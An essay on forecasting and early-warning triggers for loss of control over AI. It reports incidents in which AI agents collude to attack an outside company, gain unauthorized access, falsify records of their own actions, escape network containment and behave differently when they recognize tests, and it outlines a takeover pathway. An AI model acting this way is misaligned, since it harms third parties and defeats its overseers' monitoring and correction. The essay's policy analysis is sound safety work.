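By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

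| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The four mistakes are correlated, because someone who expected language models to improve slowly would have made all of them.

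Experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts did worse on climate questions, for example. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Part of the AI experts' better score may therefore reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own technology.

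Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

More recently, AI forecasters have made the same kind of error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution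 to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Todd's forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

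Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. People seem able to forecast some benchmarks a year ahead, at least when the trend is steady. A warning system for loss of control would especially need to forecast hacking skills well, because an AI that can break into other computers is harder to contain.

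AI may now be the best forecaster of ordinary events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, a large improvement on the 2023 and 2024 results described earlier. Nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Using AI to forecast loss of control raises a further problem, because people might not be able to trust the estimate if the forecasting system were itself unsafe.

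### From progress to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that the people who were least wrong about AI progress are also right about the danger.

One reason is that a forecast of catastrophe combines two judgments:

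chance of catastrophe = chance that very capable AI exists × chance of catastrophe if it does

The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on the chance that human-level AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Benchmark questions test only forecasts of the first. The superforecasters had given human-level AI a 1% chance of existing by 2030 but about a 75% chance by 2100. If they became certain that it would arrive by 2100 and left the second chance unchanged, their estimate of an AI catastrophe would rise from 2.1% to only 2.8%. They could therefore have been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still be consistent in thinking the risk is small.

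The second factor could also depend on how soon AI arrives. If it arrives 30 years earlier than expected, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, although they may also have better AI to help them. None of the resolved questions tests which effect is larger.

Waiting won't soon show which group's estimate is more accurate, either. If each group's estimate of an AI catastrophe is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the annual risk is about 0.03% for the superforecasters and 0.16% for the experts. Both estimates make a catastrophe unlikely in any given year, so by Bayes' rule, the four years without one since the tournament should raise the odds in favor of the lower estimate by only about half of one percent.

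### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such probabilities. They consider three ways to justify one. A forecaster can count similar past events, but they think none is similar enough to AI causing human extinction. A forecaster can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. A forecaster can also use personal judgment, but they regard a number based only on judgment as a guess that looks more precise than it is.

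They also argued that a good record on other questions doesn't show that someone can forecast rare events, because scoring rules, as with forecasts of mass killing, barely penalize errors about them. Someone could exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still score very well. Tetlock's finding that experts are especially poor at judging rare, high-stakes events supports this argument.

One reply is that the past offers some guidance if the category of events is broad enough. Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Such events therefore began at a rate of about 2% a year, and events that killed 10% were about a tenth as common. All 11 were epidemics, wars or famines. Many technologies have appeared over those centuries without causing such an event, so AI's novelty alone should not move a forecast far from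 the base rate. Steinhardt thinks AI deserves more concern than most technologies because it shares features with past causes of death on this scale. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and many copies can coordinate, as an army does.

This helps counter the claim that global catastrophes never happen. It doesn't give a probability for AI, because nobody can tell from epidemics and wars how much weight a shared feature deserves, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds on that point.

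A stronger reply is that officials can't avoid estimating the risk by refusing to name a number. Under the cost-and-loss rule, declining to take a precaution makes sense only if the risk is below some level, so an official who does nothing has made an estimate without stating it. If the tournament's two yearly figures are roughly right, both groups should accept a precaution that is worthwhile at a risk of 0.03% and reject one that requires a risk above 0.16%. Their disagreement matters only for precautions whose thresholds fall between those levels.

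The true risk could lie outside both estimates, and it probably changes from year to year. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, which is compatible with these replies. Their argument is a good reason not to base an expensive policy on the difference between 2% and 12%, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

### Counting precursors

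The alternative is to start with smaller events that have happened. Let *r* be the number of serious incidents per year and *q* the chance that any one of them grows into a catastrophe. Then:

expected catastrophes per year = *r* × *q*

If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − e^(−*rq*), which is approximately *rq* when *rq* is small. The figures in the following table are invented, and they assume that investigators know the number of incidents to within a factor of four but know very little about how likely each one is to escalate.

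| Serious incidents per year | *q* = 1 in 100,000 | *q* = 1 in 1,000 | *q* = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 2% | 18% |
| 40 | 0.04% | 4% | 33% |

The yearly risk could be from 0.01% to 33%. If investigators established that there were exactly 20 incidents a year, the range would still be 0.02% to 18%. If they instead established that one incident in 1,000 escalates, the range would narrow to 1–4%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from *q*, the chance that an incident escalates, so counting incidents more accurately can't alone produce a useful forecast.

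Atrocity researchers can measure the equivalent of *q*. About 42% of the episodes of targeted killing that Butcher and colleagues recorded met their test for genocide or politicide. No AI incident has escalated so far, so researchers can only estimate an upper limit for *q*. After 20 incidents without a catastrophe, that limit would be about 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe, or 150 years at 20 a year, and the AI systems involved would have changed many times by then.

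The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats an event at a power plant as a precursor if it left at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. Analysts calculate that chance from the failure rates of the safeguards that were still working. They can do this because they know how reactors fail and can test the pumps and valves. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The chance that their safeguards will fail is much harder to calculate, because an agent that meets an obstacle will often try another route, and a safeguard that has stopped weaker agents may fail against stronger ones.

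*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes a first step toward such an analysis by mapping how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. It treats sudden and gradual loss of control separately. The maps contain no probabilities, but they can help investigators decide which incidents to count as precursors. Counting precursors works better for sudden loss of control. If people slowly handed over decisions until they could no longer take them back, there might be no incidents to count, just as mass surveillance can grow without a clear beginning.

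### What happened in 2026

The most serious precursor so far took place in July 2026. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what some of them did over the following days. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

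About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but more than 90% of the agents active on the main message board at the height of the attack joined it. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, the investigators found agents falsifying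 parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

Activity fell sharply on July 12 because many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. An incident that dies down because the agents run out of time is less reassuring about the risk of escalation than one that a safeguard stops.

It is unclear how many precursors this incident should count as. The agents set up at least four message boards, one of which grew large. A forecaster could count one attack, four attempts at forbidden communication or 700 agents that broke the rules. Researchers who code data on mass killings have the same difficulty deciding when a second episode has begun, but here the choice could change the estimated rate of precursors several hundredfold.

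Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In August, Cotra thought that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. From there, they might influence the training of later systems until the company no longer controlled them.

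"More than halfway" measures how far the agents' behavior had moved, not the probability of escalation, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. One commenter listed ways AI might take power, from persuasion to robots, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Cotra's claim about a hidden presence is more useful to a forecaster because it has a date and is testable.

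Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

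The UK government's AI Security Institute saw such behavior far more often in a single experiment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Rates of 9 in 43 and 4 in 481 million can both be correct because most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where the model had little opportunity to do harm. A forecaster cannot infer from either rate what would happen in a new setting.

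People also disagree about what such incidents mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its hacking incidents came from misconfigured tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Both explanations can be partly true, because the faulty setup gave the model internet access but did not make the model use it.

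The British institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time but, as Anthropic notes, no longer is. The change is a sensible precaution and should reduce the number of incidents. But a forecaster who saw the count fall could wrongly conclude that the models had become safer, when they just had fewer opportunities to cause incidents.

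### When an AI system recognizes a test

Developers can gather evidence before any incident occurs by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and observing what it does. But the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

A safety test could be much less informative if dangerous models can recognize it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.3%. But if a dangerous model would recognize the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever it did, the test would catch only 8% of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the chance only to 9.7%.

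No one knows which example is closer to the truth. In its March review, METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. It also noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR still judged the risk of a catastrophe to be very low, partly because the model was already in public use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. After the British tests, Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests.

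A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. It may then do real damage while its developers think they are running an exercise. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, but they were connected to real systems.

This resembles forecasting atrocities in places such as Xinjiang or North Korea, where governments restrict observers. In both cases, a lack of bad news is weak evidence of safety. But outsiders usually know when a region is closed to journalists, so they can treat the data as missing and look for other evidence, such as satellite images. When a model recognizes a test, evaluators get a complete set of reassuring results and no sign that anything is missing.

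A government also has to decide to hide something, and the people who carry out the decision may talk. A model could behave better in tests without any plan to deceive, because its training rewarded good behavior in situations that looked like tests. In that case, there may be no secret for an informant to reveal. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on the benchmarks.

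In other ways AI developers have a large advantage over atrocity researchers. They can save nearly everything a model writes, run the same situation thousands of times with small changes, and examine the model's internal workings. Atrocity researchers could not rerun Xinjiang in 2017 to see what the authorities would have done without foreign journalists there. Developers can also compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, although a model in ordinary use can already cause harm.

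### An outside review of one company's forecast

Anthropic's August report is one of the most detailed public assessments of the risk of losing control over AI. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if the company were wrong. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, one step up from its earlier rating of very low.

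METR staff reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

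That last doubt is the most important for a forecaster. If Anthropic's methods would have rated the risk low whether it was low or high, the rating carries almost no information. The reviewers' reason for agreeing is sounder, but it will stop applying as models become more capable. Cotra makes a similar point about the whole field, which has no settled methods for measuring the risk and finds it hard to put a confident upper limit on it even a few months ahead.

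The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Other investigations have had more restrictive terms in practice. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and covered mainly one week of July, so a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access and independence like the US National Transportation Safety Board's after accidents.

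The comparison with governments that close regions fits better here, because a company decides what outsiders may see and publish. In November, METR completed a study, with much fuller access, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Unlike a closed government, Anthropic let METR disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and adds that much of the redacted material had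 several plausible interpretations even for those who had seen it.

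## Tying AI warnings to action decided in advance

METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's risk report, but publishing them did not oblige anyone to act. Aid organizations faced the same problem with flood and drought forecasts. Their answer, called anticipatory action, is to agree beforehand which actions a forecast will trigger and who will pay for them.

### How anticipatory action works

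Forecasters warned of Somalia's 2011 famine for 11 months. During several months of urgent warnings, donors gave only 47% of the money that aid agencies had requested. Within two months of the famine declaration, they had given more than the full amount. *Forecast-based financing*, by Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), links such delays to unclear responsibility, long arguments over what to do, and donors' discomfort with paying for something that might not happen. It proposes settling in advance the forecast probability that triggers each action, the funding, and who has the duty to act.

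Planners choose the threshold by using old forecasts to calculate the precision each possible threshold would have had. In one trial in England and Wales, floods followed 9 of 36 rainfall advisories, a precision of 25%. British emergency responders said that below 70% they could do little more than raise awareness.

Splitting the response into stages makes a weak forecast more useful. In Bangladesh in 2020, according to the Center for Global Development, a first trigger started preparations ten days before a predicted flood, and a second released cash to more than 23,000 very poor households five days before it. The UN's emergency fund reserves the money for the second stage, so nobody has to raise it while the river is rising (Chaves-Gonzalez, Milano and colleagues, *Anticipatory action*, 2022).

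People still make the final decision in many of these systems. In May 2020, a committee confirmed that Cyclone Amphan had passed the threshold and released the funds two days before the storm hit Bangladesh, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network. In Mozambique that December, the Red Cross and its partners overrode their trigger, which required a forecast of 120 km/h winds. The forecast for the storm Chalane was 117 km/h, but they acted because meteorologists expected it to strengthen and the area was still recovering from an earlier cyclone.

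### What it achieves and what false alarms cost

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in 438 villages in Bangladesh and Nepal. Every household in the main comparison received a flood warning and the same amount of cash as others in its country. Some got the money within days of the flood's peak and the rest at least a month later. Soon after the flood, households paid early scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption and reported better mental health. These gains were modest, and the two groups did about equally well once everyone had the money.

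The gain can be larger when early money lets people save something they would otherwise lose. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?* reports that cash and veterinary kits helped herders in Mongolia avoid heavy livestock losses in extreme winters. In other cases, early aid has made no measurable difference. Before a 2022 storm, the Mozambique Red Cross gave supplies to 855 people, who fared no better in health or property losses than similar people who received none, according to the Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact*.

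The flood trial can't show the harm a false alarm can do, because the floods came, but other cases give some idea. In 1998 many farmers in southern Africa planted less because forecasters expected El Niño to bring a drought. The drought did not come, and the public was angry, partly because many people had mistaken a raised probability for a firm prediction. *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020) warns that donors could withdraw their funding if badly calibrated triggers repeatedly sent money to places where nothing happened.

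How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on the action taken. Tropical Storm Chalane did less damage than forecast, but the 1,500 households that had received help used what they had learned to reinforce their homes again when Cyclone Eloise struck weeks later, according to Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm 'Chalane'*. Aid workers call such steps "no regrets" because they help even if the forecast is wrong. By contrast, a farmer who leaves a field unplanted because of a wrong forecast loses a harvest.

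Anticipatory action is still a small part of humanitarian work. According to Development Initiatives' *Falling short?*, the money available for it in 2023 was 0.7% of international humanitarian aid. In 2025, anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people for almost $120 million (Anticipation Hub, *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025*, 2026).

Weather-based triggers for humanitarian action depend on decades of records, which let planners calculate how often a trigger would have fired and how often it would have been right. The UN decided against a formal trigger for floods in South Sudan because it had no validated forecasts there, though it still used the data it had to prepare the areas most at risk. There is no calibrated forecast for loss of control over AI either, so a trigger for it has to be something people can observe, such as a test result or a security breach.

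### Who controls the AI triggers

Several arrangements already connect observations about AI to some kind of response.

| Arrangement | Who sets the trigger | Who sees the data | What must follow | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | OpenAI | OpenAI and evaluators it admits | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, which a board committee oversees |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic and evaluators it admits | A published argument about the risk | Anthropic |
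| Incident-reporting laws | Legislators | Regulators, mostly in confidence | A report within days | Nobody, but the company first judges whether an incident qualifies |
| Outside evaluation | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | The evaluator, then the public in redacted form | Publication | The company can redact |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule since August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | A pause in the affected run | OpenAI |
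| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI, after the event | OpenAI, which published a report | A fix and new tests before restarting | OpenAI |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | The two governments | No public commitment | Either government |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the first Critical designation, on September 1, 2026, for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards but did not require OpenAI to stop. Since 2025, OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection (*OpenAI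 says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would still keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic used to have a trigger much closer to the humanitarian kind. The company would stop training if a model reached a set capability and it could not be confident the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge partly because an executive saw little sense in binding one company while its competitors kept advancing. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy that replaced it in February a voluntary framework. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with modestly stronger safeguards and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but complains that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

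California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice suggests five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

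The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the deadlines. California counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it qualified would depend on how seriously OpenAI took its agents' falsified records. A company unsure whether an incident qualifies has a reason to decide that it doesn't. None of these laws automatically stops a training run when an incident is reported, although the EU's AI Office can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

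In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike information in a regulator's confidential file, these evaluators' findings can contradict a company in public. But neither company has announced that an evaluator will have the power to halt a training run.

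In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments do not appear to have published which incidents they must report to each other, or how quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Without such a promise, a channel may go unused in a crisis. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

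### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's monitoring rule is the closest AI equivalent of a flood trigger. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas it is usually on those giving the warning, as it was before El Fasher fell. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

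OpenAI announced the rule on August 18, along with a two-week pause in some training of models it was preparing for release. Its containment failed again on September 20. An agent doing a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The company admitted in an incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed.

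The wider pause, which lasted until October 1, resulted from a decision rather than a trigger. OpenAI would end it only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having testers attack the system again. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company later ended live internet access during frontier training. By November, OpenAI could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

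### Whether a warning shot would help

Many people expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable incident that shows what AI could do. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), a companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against relying on one. It says a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any warning would come from a weaker system, so people could blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, for example, companies might argue that the world needed better AI for defense.

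One part of this argument is now weaker, because incidents serious enough to alarm specialists occurred in 2026, while AI systems were still weak enough for people to stop them. Those incidents may not have been alarming enough for everyone else. Jen Easterly, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, points out in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that none of that summer's incidents did consequential harm, which makes them easy to dismiss.

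Past shocks offer evidence on both sides of whether the response would fit the danger. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The United States also responded quickly to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, but it did so by racing harder. Yudkowsky and Soares stress on their site that even the possibility that a laboratory leak had caused the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. They also note that the United States reacted to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to invade.

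The Iraq example illustrates how governments tend to use existing plans after a shock, whether or not those plans suit the problem. This gives both people who expect warning shots to work and people who doubt it a reason to write a good plan now.

The response to the 2026 incidents was more than the "collective shrug" that the site saw after earlier signs, but it came mostly from one company. OpenAI paused training, paid for monitoring and acted faster after the second breach than after the first. Anthropic said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping, though the leading developers had signed a joint letter about pacing their work. As the sceptics would have predicted, most of the changes dealt with networks and monitors rather than with why the agents ignored their instructions.

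OpenAI later made a broader proposal, calling for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and for proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the thresholds would be.

Easterly proposes a weekly council of AI companies and US security officials. It would send its assessment to one White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what happens next. Like the automatic policy review that the Genocide Prevention Task Force called for in 2008, this would require a decision but not specify in advance what it must be. It would help with warnings that nobody is responsible for acting on, but the official could still choose to do nothing.

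### Gaming and self-interest

Unlike rivers, companies, governments and possibly AI systems can change their behavior to avoid setting off a trigger. A government that knew the world would respond to 1,000 deaths might stop at 900 or hide any further deaths. OpenAI's proposal includes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one sign that a model has reached a threshold. A developer could avoid reaching it by ending one phase of training early and adding abilities in a later phase that barely affects perplexity. A model that recognizes a capability test might also do badly on purpose.

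Using several signals and running surprise tests both make gaming harder. Breaches are harder to game than test scores, because an outside victim such as Hugging Face may also notice them. A rule could also let officials use their judgment to act below the threshold, as the Mozambican officials did, but require anyone who declines to act above it to publish a signed explanation.

Companies have a conflict of interest in setting their own triggers, because a low threshold costs them money while the danger from a high one falls mostly on other people. Even a well-meaning company may weaken its threshold if it expects rivals to ignore theirs. Commenters discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the industry's earlier "if-then" commitments had implied that a company would stop even if others did not. It can also be unclear who is responsible inside a company. According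 to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

There is a good argument for having companies propose thresholds, because they know their systems best and can revise a rule quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A threshold written into law that year would probably have become just as outdated and been harder to change. But this is a weak argument for letting companies waive a threshold that a model has just crossed. A regulator could approve the thresholds each year and keep the power to grant exceptions.

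### A plan with four tiers

The plan below shows how such a system might work, though all its figures are invented. In the catastrophe, AI agents escape and do $100 billion of damage within a year. The four responses would avert 5%, 20%, 50% and 70% of that loss. The last column shows the result of applying the cost-and-loss rule.

| Signal | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Action | Cost | Responsible body | Worth taking above |
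|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks a rule inside a sealed test | 0.01% | Report within 72 hours and search the logs for similar cases | $200,000 | The company | 0.004% |
| An agent reaches the internet or an outside computer without permission | 0.1% | Stop the run until outside evaluators confirm the fix | $10 million | The company stops; the evaluators approve the restart | 0.05% |
| Many agents attack an outside system together or hide their actions | 1% | Pause all work on equally capable models at that company for 30 days | $300 million | National regulator | 0.6% |
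| Agents run outside the company's control and resist removal | 10% | Pause the most advanced training at every company and notify other governments | $5 billion | Governments, through an agreed channel | 7% |

The July attack on Hugging Face belongs in the third tier, and the less serious September breach belongs in the second. OpenAI responded to the attack with a partial pause and to the breach with a much wider one. Under this plan, OpenAI would have begun the wider pause as soon as it discovered the July attack.

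Almost every activation would look like a mistake. Suppose second-tier signals occur five times a year. Over ten years, companies would stop 50 runs at a total cost of $500 million and avert an expected $1 billion in losses. But there is a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) that none of the 50 signals would have led to a catastrophe even if nobody had acted, and critics could then point to a decade of expensive pauses with no visible benefit. The regulator should therefore publish the expected number of false alarms before the plan starts, so that nobody mistakes a decade without a catastrophe for proof that the thresholds are wrong. It also helps to choose actions that are useful even after a false alarm, such as spending a week closing a gap in a network filter that no agent would have exploited again.

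The probabilities are the weakest part of the plan. If the true chances were a third of those in the table, none of the four actions would be worth its cost. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, all four would be worth taking even if the probability estimates were 100 times too high. Writing the numbers down at least lets critics see which assumption they reject and lets the regulator revise it after each incident.

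The plan would also need rehearsals. Mozambique's Red Cross had practiced a full activation weeks before Chalane, and the real activation still strained its supply chain. Regulators could order unannounced drills that require a company to halt a run, find the logs and reach the evaluators on a holiday weekend. A drill might have revealed a faulty kill switch before September 20.
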